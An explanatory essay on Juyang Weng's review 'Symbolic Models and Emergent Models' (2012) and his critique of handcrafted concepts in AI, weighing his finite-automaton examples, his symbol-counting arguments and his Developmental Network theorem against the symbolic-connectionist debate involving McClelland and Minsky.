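# Juyang Weng's "Symbolic Models and Emergent Models" and His Critique of Symbolic AI

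## The review and the dispute it entered

*Symbolic Models and Emergent Models* (2012) is a review article on computational models of the mind by Juyang Weng, a computer scientist then at Michigan State University. It appeared online in June 2011 and in print in March 2012, in the *IEEE Transactions on Autonomous Mental Development* (volume 4, number 1, pages 29–53). Weng cites about 260 works. He divides the models into two classes by where their internal concepts come from. In a symbolic model, a human designer chooses the concepts and fixes their boundaries. In an emergent model, the internal representation forms as the system senses and acts, and nobody puts in concepts about the outside world by hand.

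Researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive science had debated similar questions for half a century before Weng wrote, usually calling the two sides "symbolic" and "connectionist". He surveys that debate and tries to redefine the division between the two sides.

### Symbols and networks

A representation is whatever a system uses internally to stand for things when it decides what to do. Weng (2003), in *Autonomous Mental Development*, gave the record Apple = (shape, weight, color) as a simple symbolic example. Someone assigned each slot a meaning in advance, each attribute has its own slot, and each apple in the world gets one record. He contrasted this with a digital photo written as a column of numbers, one per pixel. No single number in the column means "apple", and a second photo of the same apple would give a different column.

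Symbolic AI works with structures like the apple example. Two long-running projects of this kind are Allen Newell's Soar and John Anderson's ACT (later ACT-R). Each has a set of if-then rules and a working memory full of symbol structures. When the "if" part of a rule matches something in memory, the "then" part changes the memory or triggers an action. An arithmetic rule might be "if the goal is to add a column and the column holds a 3 and a 4, then write 7". In 1976 Newell and Herbert Simon generalized from the early success of such programs to the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that a system of this sort "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Eliasmith and Bechtel (2003), in *Symbolic versus Subsymbolic Computation and Representation*, point out that this is a very strong claim, because it implies that every intelligent system is a symbol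 system and that any symbol system can be intelligent if it is large enough.

Connectionists start from the brain instead. Their models are networks of simple units, each with a numerical level of activity that it passes on to other units through connections of different strengths. The network learns by using a general rule to adjust those strengths in response to experience. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1958, an early example, had a grid of photocells wired at random to a layer of intermediate units, which fed response units through adjustable connections. It learned to recognise letters of the alphabet without being given definitions of them. In later connectionist networks, a concept usually corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units, and a single unit takes part in many patterns.

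The fortunes of the two camps moved in opposite directions. In the late 1960s, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks of Rosenblatt's type cannot perform some computations, and interest in them declined. It returned in the mid-1980s with backpropagation, a learning rule that works through several layers of connections. Within a few years, meetings of the Cognitive Science Society had begun to look like "connectionist pep rallies", according to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky.

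Each camp had a fair criticism of the other. Symbolic programs tended to break down completely when a small part was damaged, and they learned mostly by regrouping existing symbols, which leaves the origin of new symbols unexplained. Networks seemed to lack the structure that lets anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". Eliasmith and Bechtel reviewed the evidence on both sides in 2003 and found that neither approach obviously explained more of human cognition.

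### The dispute around 2010

By the time Weng wrote his review, many neural network researchers no longer treated symbols as the building blocks of the mind. James McClelland, a Stanford psychologist and one of the founders of modern connectionism, set out their position in *Emergence in Cognitive Science* (2010), written for the thirtieth anniversary of the Cognitive Science Society. He saw symbols and rules as approximate descriptions of what many simpler processes produce together. He compared them to the gas laws of physics, which are short, useful descriptions of the result of very complicated molecular collisions. But he thought symbolic descriptions have trouble capturing how graded and context-dependent human behavior is.

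McClelland gave the example of a network that David Rumelhart and colleagues built in the 1980s, whose connections recorded how often various furnishings occur together in rooms. Switching on "oven" and "sink" made the network settle into a pattern that an observer would call a kitchen, although the researchers had stored no separate description of a kitchen. A sofa also fit the network's bedroom pattern better than its kitchen pattern, a difference of degree that a fixed list of kitchen contents would miss. McClelland also used English verbs as an example. A model with one rule for regular past tenses and a list of exceptions has to list "kept" as an exception, even though it is nearly regular, only a slight reduction of what the rule would produce. He argued that a single learned system handles such half-regular words better than a rule plus a list.

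The symbolic side had changed as well. Its leading work around 2010 used structured probabilistic models, which treat thinking as choosing the most probable of several candidate structures built from discrete symbols. In *Letting structure emerge*, McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues (2010) accepted the use of probabilities but doubted that children or adults select among such structures at all. Part of their evidence was an error that infants make. After finding a toy several times at place A, babies of eight to ten months watch an experimenter hide it at place B and then reach for A anyway. On the traditional account, babies this age do not yet believe that objects exist independently of their own actions. The rival model contains no beliefs about objects and instead has a field of neuron-like units representing the direction of a reach, in which the sight of the hiding competes with the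 memory of earlier reaches. Experimenters guided by this model could make the error come and go by changing the delay or the number of earlier reaches, and they correctly predicted that babies would sometimes reach back to A even when no toy was hidden.

That is good evidence that a neat description in terms of beliefs can miss the cause of a behaviour, but it concerns reaching in infancy, and the symbolic programs had done best at logic and puzzles. McClelland, an emergentist himself, acknowledged that most emergentist models dealt with simple tasks, such as reading single words, or with highly simplified versions of harder ones. He judged that neither approach had yet captured everyday human abilities in real settings. The balance has since shifted a long way toward the emergentist side. Today's large language models are neural networks, and *The Emergent Mind*, a podcast episode with McClelland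 from the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, traces their architectures back to networks first developed to study the brain.

### Weng's route to the review

McClelland hoped that new lines of work might close the gap, among them a branch of robotics in which Weng was a central figure. Weng had begun in computer vision, with a 1993 book on recovering motion and shape from sequences of images. From 1991 he and two colleagues built Cresceptron, a layered network that learned to recognise objects in natural scenes. In his curriculum vitae, Weng (2025) calls it the first deep learning network for natural three-dimensional scenes. His later robots, SAIL and Dav, had to learn while moving about, as people taught them.

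This programme is called autonomous mental development. Weng and six co-authors, including McClelland, first proposed it to American funding agencies in a white paper in October 2000, and then to a wider readership in *Science* in January 2001. In *Computational Autonomous Mental Development*, Weng, McClelland and colleagues (2000) use "mental" to cover cognitive and behavioural skills in people, higher animals and machines.

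*Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals*, the *Science* article by Weng, McClelland and colleagues, contrasts two ways of making an intelligent machine. A traditional engineer starts with a task, designs a representation for it, and writes a program that uses the representation. If the machine learns, it adjusts parameters within that representation. A developmental engineer designs a body suited to the robot's surroundings and writes a developmental program, a set of general learning rules that are not specific to any task. The robot starts running at its "birth", and people raise it by interacting with it in real time. In 2003, Weng expressed the difference in two formulas, where H is the human developer, E is the conditions in which the machine will work, and T is the task. Traditional engineering produces an agent A = H(E, T), while developmental engineering produces a newborn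 agent A(0) = H(E), which does not depend on the task. Everything the robot later knows about a task must come through its sensors and effectors, the parts with which it perceives and acts.

The group had some biological reason to think that general rules could be enough. When experimenters rerouted the optic nerves of young ferrets into the auditory pathway, the part of the brain that normally handles sound gradually developed a representation typical of the visual cortex, and the animals learned to perform visual tasks with it. This supports the idea that sight and hearing share learning principles. It is weaker evidence that such principles can produce language or planning, which the group also hoped to explain.

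The robots of the time could do rather little. After a person pushed SAIL through the corridors of a large building, it could navigate similar places using two video cameras. It learned to attend to toys and reach for them, and its trainers shaped its behaviour with "good" and "bad" buttons. Weng and colleagues reported these abilities in a few sentences, without success rates, in an article that ended by requesting a dedicated funding programme. The field did get its own journal, which published Weng's review. Weng had been an associate editor there since 2008, and the IEEE has since renamed it *Transactions on Cognitive and Developmental Systems*.

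### A machine with four states

To compare his networks with symbolic models, Weng needed a symbolic model simple enough to analyse completely. He chose the finite automaton, a standard object in the theory of computation. It has a finite set of input symbols, usually written Σ, a finite set of states Q, and a rule that fixes the next state from the current state and the next input:

δ: Q × Σ → Q

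The automaton's only record of its past inputs is its current state. The textbook version only accepts or rejects a string of symbols. Weng has the automaton output its current state instead, so that it can model an agent.

Weng (2011), in *Why Have We Passed “Neural Networks Do Not Abstract Well”?*, an article for the magazine of the International Neural Network Society, works through an example with four states. The inputs are English words, and the main transitions are these:

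| Current state | Next word | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| z1 (start) | "young" | z2 ("young") |
| z1 (start) | "kitten" | z3 ("kitten" or equivalent) |
| z2 ("young") | "cat" | z3 ("kitten" or equivalent) |
| z3 ("kitten" or equivalent) | "looks" or "stares" | z4 ("kitten looks" or equivalent) |

The phrase "young cat" takes the machine from z1 through z2 to z3, while the single word "kitten" takes it directly to z3. The machine's state is its only record of earlier input, so from z3 it behaves the same way in both cases, and "looks" leads to z4. The machine is abstracting in the sense that matters for the dispute, because it treats different inputs as the same when the difference between them is irrelevant.

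The automaton's four states sort the infinitely many possible strings of words into four groups, and the machine treats strings in the same group as equivalent. It can handle "young cat stares" or "kitten well looks" correctly without the designer listing either one. But the designer had to decide that "kitten" and "young cat" belong together, and somebody had to turn the sight of an animal into the word "cat" before the machine received any input.

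Weng regards the finite automaton as the common denominator of many more sophisticated symbolic models, including hidden Markov models, which infer a hidden sequence of states from noisy observations, and Bayesian networks, which link variables by conditional probabilities. On this view, what holds for the kitten machine bears on the probabilistic models that McClelland and his colleagues were disputing. The grouping is loose, since a Bayesian network need not involve a sequence of states. For Weng, a person decides beforehand what each node means in all these models, and probabilities only sharpen the boundaries between nodes.

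### Two ways of relating the two kinds of representation

Weng writes in the review's abstract that many emergent models work on low-level sensory data such as image pixels, while many symbolic models deal with high-level abstract symbols, and that researchers had paid little attention to what lies between. He attributes this mainly to ignorance about how representations could form by themselves inside a closed skull, using only information from its two exposed ends, the sensory and the motor. He adds that the situation is changing, and he reviews the major agent models with this question of representation in mind. His index terms range from speech recognition and text understanding to robotics and neural networks.

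The kitten example helps explain why Weng equates abstract symbols with "action" symbols. A child who sees a kitten and a child who hears the words "young cat" receive very different signals, but both may respond with the same action, saying "kitten". A later paper, Weng, Luciw and Zhang's *Brain-Like Emergent Temporal Processing* (2013), places the brain's states at its effector end, where an action can represent what many different sensations have in common.

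Weng then offers two ways to relate symbolic and emergent representations. One is a definition that classifies a representation by whether a designer supplied its contents and boundaries. *A Survey of Artificial Cognitive Systems* (Vernon, Metta and Sandini, 2007) had already divided the field into cognitivist systems, which are built on physical symbols, emergent systems, and attempts to combine the two. Weng's test is stricter because any handcrafted part makes a model symbolic.

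The other distinction, on this account, is that a symbolic representation corresponds to behaviour that people have observed from outside the brain and described in their own symbols, while an emergent representation is inside the brain. Weng and colleagues apply this to the finite automaton, which they call an external symbolic model of the brain's behaviour over time. An observer who noticed that a child responds alike to "kitten" and "young cat" could draw the four-state machine and use it to predict the child's next response. The drawing would be accurate even though nothing in the child's head is labelled z3.

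This comes close to McClelland's view of symbols as useful descriptions of something else. But McClelland asks whether symbols actually cause behaviour or summarise it, while Weng asks who put the concepts in the model. A model could explain human behaviour well and still fail Weng's test.

Abstraction remains the hard part for emergent models, and in the review's abstract Weng writes only that it "seems possible". Symbolic models, he observes, get their abstraction from human handcrafting. The brain appears never to receive or produce computer symbols, such as the numerical codes that stand for letters in a text file, so it would have to reach abstraction some other way. In the magazine article of October 2011, four months after the review went online, Weng went much further and announced that a network he had designed can abstract as well as any finite automaton.

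## Weng's case against handcrafted concepts

The same magazine article sets out Weng's objections to symbolic models. He writes that they use representations that a person has handcrafted for a particular task, while an emergent representation contains no handcrafted content and no handcrafted boundaries for concepts about the environment outside the body.

A concept's content is what it stands for, and its boundary separates what falls under it from what does not. The designer of the kitten automaton supplied both. Weng's ban on handcrafted concepts extends to genes, so a concept of "snake" that evolution had wired into a brain would not be emergent either. But the ban applies only to concepts about the outside world, so an engineer can still choose the number of pixels in a robot's camera, or write its learning rules, without making the model symbolic.

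### Which models count as symbolic

In *Brains as Naturally Emerging Turing Machines* (2015), Weng sorted all computational networks into the two classes. By his rule, a single handcrafted part makes a model symbolic. The table applies this rule to some typical systems.

| System | What people decide | What it learns from data | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton written by hand | Inputs, states and transitions | Nothing | Symbolic |
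| Hidden Markov model for speech | Which sound each state stands for | Probabilities | Symbolic |
| Bayesian network for diagnosis | The list of illnesses and symptoms | Probabilities | Symbolic |
| Neural network fed measurements such as wing length | Which measurements to take | Connection strengths | Symbolic |
| Feed-forward neural network fed raw pixels | Number of units, learning rule | Connection strengths, and so what each inner unit responds to | Emergent |

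Three of the symbolic systems in the table learn, sometimes from large amounts of data. In the speech model, engineers decide that one state stands for a "k" and another for a "t", then train each state on recordings of its sound. The resulting probabilities help the model tell an unclear "k" from an unclear "t". Weng still considers these states symbolic because a person chose each one's meaning and training data. Similarly, a diagnostic network can learn from patient records how often flu causes fever, but it does not add a node for an illness that nobody has named.

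Weng's definition of a symbolic model depends on how a particular model was built, but his list classifies whole types of model, so the two do not always agree. For example, engineers can train a hidden Markov model on unlabelled data, fixing only the number of states and letting training determine what each state responds to. Such a model seems emergent by his definition because nobody specified what its states represent, yet Weng lists all hidden Markov models as symbolic.

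Weng has also tightened the rule over time. In 2011 he classed ordinary feed-forward networks with gradient-based learning, which reduce their errors through many small adjustments, as using emergent representations. Weng (2020), in *Conscious Intelligence Requires Lifelong Autonomous Programming For General Purposes*, excludes convolution, a standard technique in image recognition. A convolutional network applies the same connection strengths at every position in an image, so a feature learned in one corner works everywhere else. The designer has built in the assumption that a thing stays the same when it moves, though no knowledge of any particular object. Weng was just as strict about his own early work. In *A Model for Auto-Programming for General Purposes* (2018), he pointed out that Cresceptron needed a human trainer to outline each object, which meant that the trainer did part of the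 visual task.

### Why he avoids the word "connectionist"

In 2007, Vernon and colleagues classified connectionist systems as "emergent", but Weng thinks the word "connectionist" is misleading. A Bayesian network is also a set of connected nodes with a representation distributed over them, so having connections does not distinguish emergent models from symbolic ones. Weng notes that Michael Jordan and Christopher Bishop used the name "neural networks" for models he would call symbolic.

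Weng's deeper objection to the word "connectionist" is that it describes a style of computation but not how internal representations arise without a programmer's knowledge of the task. Two networks could have identical wiring, even if an engineer had labelled the units of one in advance and the units of the other had acquired their roles through learning. Both would be connectionist in the ordinary sense, but only the second could be emergent. Weng himself still used the older term in 2015, when he described "symbolism and connectionism" as the two major schools of AI.

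### Unknown tasks and a closed skull

Weng's main argument is about when a designer could build a concept into a machine. Since a developmental program is not specific to any task, the same program might run in a robot that later learns to cook and in another that learns to drive. Weng says the programmer does not need to know what the machine's future states will mean, because those meanings will exist only in the minds of its future teachers and in the trained networks.

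In the 2018 paper, Weng specifies that everything in the internal area gets its initial settings at time zero, after which the skull closes and nobody may manipulate the area directly. A teacher can still use the sensory and motor ends, to show the robot a kitten or guide its arm through a movement, but cannot add an internal node for kittens. Designers can't handcraft the concepts beforehand either, because they don't yet know which ones the tasks will require. The concepts therefore have to form inside, from the signals at the two ends.

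This conclusion is reasonable for a machine that meets both conditions, but engineers do not have to accept either one. People routinely inspect and rewrite the internals of programs. Part of Weng's reason for requiring a closed skull is biological. In the 2020 paper on consciousness, he asks how a brain could be aware of what a neurosurgeon had done inside it.

Weng also gives a practical reason, using the example of a driver who enters a country with unfamiliar road signs in a new language. The driver can pull over and start to learn the signs, but a symbolic driving assistant cannot, because its designer did not provide for this language and is no longer around. The manufacturer could send an update, but somebody would first have to notice the new signs, work out what they mean and write the new symbols, so people would be doing the learning instead of the machine. This is a good reason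 to want a machine that can learn by itself, but a weaker reason to forbid updates to such a machine.

Another problem with the argument is that a developer who does not know the machine's task may still know some of the concepts it will need, because Weng's developer does know the conditions in which it will work. Someone who cannot say whether a robot will cook or drive can still say that it will meet solid objects, and that these continue to exist when it looks away. Weng's argument does not rule out building in that knowledge before the skull closes. He would need a further reason to exclude such general concepts, and psychologists disagree about whether human infants start with some of them.

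### Whose abstraction is it?

Weng does not give a symbolic machine credit for the abstraction, even when the machine works well. One of his examples from 2018 is an automaton that reads expressions such as T ∧ F ∧ T ∧ T, where T means true, F means false and ∧ means "and", and works out whether the expression is true. It has six states, one of them for invalid expressions, and three possible inputs, so the designer fills in a table of 18 entries. The machine is in the same state after reading T as after reading T ∧ T, because all that matters for the rest of the calculation is that everything so far has been true.

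Suppose some expressions use τ in place of T and φ in place of F. The machine can handle them if the designer adds two columns to the table and copies the entries for T and F into them. By copying the entries, the designer does the abstraction. Weng compares this case to traffic signals that look different but mean the same thing.

The designer's documents record that τ means "true", but nothing in the machine does. The machine would run exactly the same way if someone replaced every label with a nonsense word. Weng concludes that the machine "does not truly understand" its symbols, and that the power of abstraction lies in the human designer.

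Weng is right about where the grouping came from, but the automaton is still useful, since it gives correct answers for expressions of any length. His point about understanding is also weaker than he suggests, because labels play no part in a neural network's computation either. He writes that the Developmental Network, the three-area network he offers as an alternative, represents an object's type, its location and an intention all in the same way, as patterns of firing in the motor area. The network differs from the automaton in that it connects these patterns to cameras and muscles and can acquire more of them. Who made the abstraction therefore matters most when something new turns up, because a person then has to add a column to the automaton.

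### Counting the symbols

Weng also argues that handcrafting would be impossible in practice, because the world would require too many symbols. Suppose that each input involves c concepts and that each concept can have v values. A designer who wants a separate symbol for every combination needs v^c of them. In the magazine article, Weng takes 22 concepts with four values each, such as "unknown", "low", "high" and "do not care":

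4^22 = 17,592,186,044,416, or about 1.8 × 10^13

The human brain has roughly 8.6 × 10^10 neurons, so there would be about 200 times as many symbols as neurons. Nineteen concepts would be enough for the symbols to outnumber the neurons. Weng's concepts are ordinary ones, including an object's shape, weight, fragility, edibility, price and owner. His list actually has 23 entries, which would make the number of symbols four times larger.

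The same applies to the machine's states. Designers have to decide which situations are equivalent and can share a state, as "kitten" and "young cat" do. They can't examine trillions of situations, so they write general conditions for each state and cannot check every case the conditions cover. Weng considers this one reason symbolic systems are brittle.

In 2018 Weng extended the argument to attention. A driver looking at a street may need to consider one car, a car and a pedestrian, or any other combination of the things in view. If the automaton's table has a column for every possible combination, n things require 2^n columns, which is more than a trillion for a street with 40 things.

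The arithmetic is correct, but a designer does not have to write a symbol for each combination. A record with 22 slots and four possible values per slot needs only 22 × 4 = 88 values, and a computer can store any one of the 17.6 trillion combinations in 44 bits. A single rule can also cover many combinations. "If the object is very fragile, grip it gently" covers a quarter of them, and the designer can write it without considering price or owner.

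Weng relies on the same saving when he describes his own network. If each of n concepts has four values plus "do not care", there are 5^n possible actions, and he says that a symbolic model needs 5^n state symbols where his network's motor area needs only 4n neurons. For 22 concepts, that is about 2.4 × 10^15 symbols against 88 neurons. But the saving comes from representing the concepts separately, which a designer can also do by hand, and Weng's comparison assumes that only the network does this.

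Bayesian networks, which Weng classes as symbolic, exist largely to avoid this kind of explosion. A complete table of probabilities for 22 four-valued variables would have 4^22 entries. A Bayesian network instead breaks the joint probability into a product of smaller pieces, one for each variable given the few others that directly influence it (its "parents"):

P(x₁, …, x₂₂) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(x₂₂ | parents of x₂₂)

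If no variable has more than two parents, each piece needs at most 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 numbers, because the fourth probability in each case follows from the other three. The whole network then needs at most 22 × 48 = 1,056 numbers.

This works only if most of the variables have little direct influence on one another, and if the designer or a learning procedure has correctly identified the ones that do. If the right action depended on all 22 concepts at once, in no regular way, separate slots would not help. Weng's own description suggests that the problem is easier than that. He says that the full table for human common sense would be enormous but "extremely sparse", and that his network stores only the entries it has encountered. A symbolic program could also leave out the unused entries, but its designer would have to guess which ones those were.

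The count therefore shows that nobody could build a common-sense machine as one giant lookup table. In 2018, Weng went further and wrote that he had proved the brain to be "free of symbols for a complexity reason". The number of combinations cannot prove that, because a brain could combine symbols from a modest set.

### The attribute that nobody included

Somebody still has to choose the 22 concepts, and Weng's objection to this is much stronger. In his example, a designer whose robot only has to find apples can describe them by shape and colour and leave out weight. If the owner later wants the robot to pack the apples, weight matters, but the description doesn't include it. More practice will not help, because the robot can only adjust the values of attributes it already has, so it cannot distinguish apples that differ only in weight.

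Leaving out weight was sensible for the original task and became a mistake only when the task changed. The example therefore supports the argument about unknown tasks better than the large numbers do. Adding more attributes in advance reduces the risk, but a designer cannot include everything that might later matter.

A robot that learns from its raw signals might discover weight on its own, for instance from the effort of lifting. But it would need a sensor that responds to that effort, and the designer decides which sensors it has. Weng's definition allows people to design the body, so an emergent system can also lack something a later task requires.

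### Brittle, unable to develop, or unable to be intelligent?

Weng claims that handcrafted systems are brittle, cannot develop, and cannot reach the higher forms of intelligence. His arguments support some of these claims better than others.

The claim about brittleness is the easiest to accept, at least as Weng put it in 2015, when he wrote that handcrafted modules for particular problems are expensive to develop and produce a brittle system "in uncontrolled natural settings". The restriction to natural settings matters because handcrafted symbols can work well in a board game. In the 2020 paper he criticizes the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo because people supplied the positions and moves as symbols, which kept the machines away from the physical game. Yet both programs beat world-class human players. Every point on a Go board is empty, black or white, so the designers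 could account for every possibility, which they could not be sure of doing for a street.

The claim about development is also well supported if the system's whole vocabulary is fixed. Weng says that such a machine can learn only recombinations of the symbols people picked for it. This is nearly true by definition, and the apple robot shows why it matters. But recombination allows more than he implies. By his own arithmetic, 88 values can form 17.6 trillion different descriptions, and every computer program is a recombination of a small set of instructions.

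A more serious difficulty is that Weng classes some systems as symbolic even though this argument doesn't apply to them. A robot with a handcrafted map of space and a learned visual system counts as symbolic because one part is handcrafted, yet its visual system could keep acquiring new categories for as long as the robot runs. The apple example shows the problem with fixing all the attributes in advance, but it gives no reason to think that fixing a few prevents the rest from developing.

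Weng made his strongest claim, that autonomous mental development is necessary for higher intelligence, in other papers. In *Muddy Tasks and the Necessity of Autonomous Mental Development*, he proposed rating tasks by their "muddiness", a composite of several factors that is supposed to measure how much intelligence a task requires. He also argued that muddy tasks require autonomous mental development in *Task Muddiness, Intelligence Metrics, and the Necessity of Autonomous Mental Development* (2008). One of his examples of a muddy task was the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. Five vehicles completed the course that October, using software that engineers had built for the race. They did so without the kind of development Weng had in mind, though none of them could have learned a different task.

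To get from "cannot develop" to "cannot be generally intelligent", Weng must also assume that general intelligence requires a machine to keep forming new concepts without human help. That is plausible, and the driver among unfamiliar signs illustrates it well. But this premise would exclude only systems whose concepts are all fixed, which are not all the systems Weng calls symbolic.

Large language models make the stricter version of Weng's position difficult to maintain. Nobody writes their internal concepts by hand, which supports his case. But they take in text as numerical codes, which Weng noted the brain appears never to receive. They also learn mostly from stored collections of text, whereas his later conditions require natural signals from sensors and learning from one moment to the next. Yet they can do a very wide range of tasks that nobody programmed individually.

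Handcrafted symbols also contribute to what these networks learn. *Whither Symbols?* (2025) points out that modern networks show rapid learning and compositionality, the ability to combine familiar parts into new wholes, after training on data generated by symbolic systems. As Weng would have predicted, the designers did not have to build those symbols into the network, but people had already put a great deal of abstraction into the data.

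## Whether learned networks can abstract

Weng's case against handcrafted concepts depends on learned networks being able to form abstract concepts of their own. Marvin Minsky's proofs about Rosenblatt's networks had helped turn researchers away from them. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) called purely numerical networks "inherently deficient in abilities to reason well". He granted that they showed promise in recognising patterns and retrieving knowledge, but found them far weaker at parsing sentences, analysing causes and reasoning towards a goal.

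One of Minsky's explanations concerned memory. To understand "the cat that the dog chased ran away", a reader has to remember the cat while working out what the dog did, then return to the cat. In a uniform network the same units do both, so the second task disturbs the first unless the network has enough short-term memory. Minsky also objected that a trained network can do only what it has learned, and that teaching it something else generally means changing all its connection strengths.

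Minsky criticized symbolic systems just as strongly. In his view they could not handle near misses, analogies or exceptions to rules, and he wanted larger systems that combined the two approaches. Weng takes from Minsky's article only that symbolic models are logical and neat while connectionist models are analogical and scruffy. But Minsky's complaint about networks was mainly that people tried to build them with as little designed structure as possible. Weng shares much of that aim, so he had particular reason to answer the complaint.

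Michael Jordan, who had worked on neural networks in the 1980s, renewed the objection in August 2011. According to Weng, Jordan opened a memorial lecture for David Rumelhart by saying that neural networks do not abstract well and that he would talk about symbolic methods instead. Weng's account includes no argument for this claim. The doubt was familiar enough that *Panel Session*, a conference discussion, asked whether connectionist models would ever perform goal-directed reasoning.

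Weng replied in the magazine article two months after the lecture, conceding that conventional networks learn slowly and inexactly and that "they do not abstract well". He therefore rejects the gradient-based learning that mainstream deep learning depends on, and bases his argument on a different kind of network.

### The Developmental Network

The Developmental Network has three areas. The sensory area, X, holds the current input, such as an image. The motor area, Z, drives the muscles. The internal area, Y, lies between them and has two-way connections with each. A teacher can set the pattern in Z, for example by guiding a robot's arm, and the pattern then serves as an input. Otherwise, the network produces the pattern itself, as an action.

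The motor pattern also serves as the network's state. For the kitten automaton, four motor neurons are enough, and the pattern (0, 1, 0, 0) can stand for "young". Each internal neuron receives both the sensory pattern and the motor pattern, just as the automaton's rule uses both the next word and the current state.

An internal neuron stores one sensory pattern and one motor pattern as its connection strengths, and it compares them with what is now in X and Z. Weng first scales each pattern to length 1, so that a large image cannot drown out a small motor area. The neuron's score then comes to

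score = ½ × (sensory match + motor match)

Each match is the cosine of the angle between the stored pattern and the current one. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they have no active parts in common. Brightness doesn't affect the match, because halving every pixel value leaves the direction unchanged.

Suppose the network is in the state "young" and the next word is "cat". If the patterns for different words and states do not overlap, four internal neurons would score as follows:

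| What the neuron has stored | Sensory match | Motor match | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" in the state "young" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "cat" in the start state | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| "looks" in the state "young" | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| "looks" in the state "kitten" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the simplest version, only the neuron with the highest score fires. The automaton returns to its start when "cat" appears without "young" before it, so a neuron that recognised only the word "cat" would give the wrong next state.

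The winning neuron then learns. If it is firing for the nth time, its connection strengths change by this rule:

new strengths = (n − 1)/n × old strengths + 1/n × current input

At the first firing, n is 1, so the neuron replaces its old strengths with the whole input. At the second firing, the old and new patterns count equally, and after that the neuron holds the average of all the inputs it has fired for.

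To teach the network that a young cat is a kitten, a teacher shows it "cat" while it is in the state "young". If no internal neuron scores at least 0.9999, the network adds one that stores this pair of patterns. The teacher then sets the motor area to the pattern for "kitten", and the new neuron's connection to that pattern grows stronger. The next time "cat" follows "young", the neuron fires and the network moves to "kitten" without help.

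### What the theorem covers

Weng's main theorem is that such a network can learn any finite automaton, one transition at a time, and make no errors afterwards. The network needs a single demonstration of each transition, which takes two updates. The proof assumes that a teacher sets the motor area at every new transition, that each symbol always arrives as the same pattern, and that the network can add an internal neuron for each transition. In the simple learning mode Weng describes, the network also suppresses its response to backgrounds.

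The result answers one of Minsky's objections well. Each new transition gets its own neuron and leaves the other neurons unchanged, so the network can learn new transitions without forgetting old ones. Weng's network learns an automaton's transitions by observation. Frasconi and colleagues in 1995, and Omlin and Giles in 1996, had already made networks that computed such transitions, but, as Weng points out, they programmed the networks to do so.

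Weng also denies that the network learns only by rote. Once a teacher has shown it that "young cat" and "kitten" lead to the same state, it applies everything it has learned about "kitten" to "young cat", even in new sequences. He wrongly claims that no conventional database could do this, however large its memory. A table that lists the next state for each pair of state and word would do the same if a program looked up each new state in turn. The transfer comes from merging the two phrases into one state, which works just as well in the handwritten automaton. Unlike the table and the automaton, the network works on patterns instead of symbols, and can respond to a pattern that only resembles one it has stored.

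According to two further theorems, the network responds optimally to such unfamiliar patterns, in the sense of maximum likelihood, given its experience and limited number of neurons. They apply whether the network stops learning after copying the automaton or continues. But this optimality depends on how the network measures resemblance, and Minsky had warned that even a seemingly neutral design contains an assumption about which things are similar.

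If one picture shows a white kitten on the left of a black background and another shows the same kitten on the right, no pixel is bright in both, so the sensory match between them is 0. A white rabbit in the kitten's original position would match the first picture fairly well. The basic network would therefore have to learn about kittens in both places. A convolutional network avoids this, but only through the kind of built-in assumption that Weng came to forbid.

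Minsky's point about nested sentences also still holds despite the theorem. An automaton with a fixed number of states can keep track of only a limited number of unfinished clauses, and a network that copies it exactly has the same limit. People lose track after a few levels too, so the limit may matter little for a model of the mind. In his 2015 paper on brains and Turing machines, Weng went beyond finite automata, using the fact that a Turing machine consists of a finite controller and an unlimited tape.

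### Experiments and the teacher's share

Weng supports the theory with several earlier experiments. Versions of the network recognised objects seen from all sides, found objects against complex natural backgrounds, and learned some early language. Another version's task was to label parts of speech and group words into phrases in text from the *Wall Street Journal*. The magazine article lists these experiments without scores. In their 2013 paper on temporal processing, Weng, Luciw and Zhang report almost perfect recognition in tests on video data kept separate from the training data.

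The text experiments show that the network can handle more than toy automata, but they are weak evidence that it can find abstractions. Grammarians had worked out the categories "noun" and "verb" long before the experiments, so a network that learns to apply them has learned an abstraction from people.

The same is true of the theorem. In the kitten example, the teacher decides that "young cat" and "kitten" should produce the same motor pattern. A clearer example is Weng's automaton for logical expressions, whose designer had to copy 12 table entries to add τ and φ as alternative signs for "true" and "false". Under the conditions of the theorem, a teacher would have to demonstrate the same 12 transitions to the network, once each. Weng gave the automaton's human designer all the credit for its abstraction, and by that standard the teacher deserves all the credit for the network's. His proof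 establishes that a network can hold an abstraction, but it doesn't show that a network can discover one.

Weng replies that the teacher works only through the learner's body and doesn't directly alter the network's internals. He says the automaton in the theorem represents the knowledge of a whole society, which a learner picks up piece by piece from many people between childhood and adulthood.

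This is a good answer to the charge that Weng handcrafted the concepts, because children also get most of their concepts from other people, and nobody concludes that they cannot abstract. But parents teach much less thoroughly than the theorem requires. A parent may correct a child who calls a kitten a dog, whereas the network's teacher must supply the right motor pattern for every new combination of word and state, most of which children fill in for themselves. Weng acknowledged that autonomous thinking, including creativity, still needed much work.

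### Symbolic structure that nobody put in

Better evidence has come from networks whose trainers supply only questions and answers. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to manipulate lists of up to six letters, for example turning Q M Z into Z M Q. One half of each network converts the list into a vector (a row of numbers), and the other half produces the answer from that vector. The trainers never specified what the vector should look like.

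Ten copies of one such network learned to reverse lists from 50,000 examples, then reversed every list in an unseen test set. There are 26 + 26² + … + 26⁶ = 321,272,406 possible lists of one to six letters, so the examples covered about one in 6,400. A finite automaton that had to store a whole list in its state would need a separate transition for each of the 321 million lists. Weng's network would need a neuron and a demonstration for each one, unless it could write the letters down and look back at them. The trained networks evidently learned some regularity that made this unnecessary.

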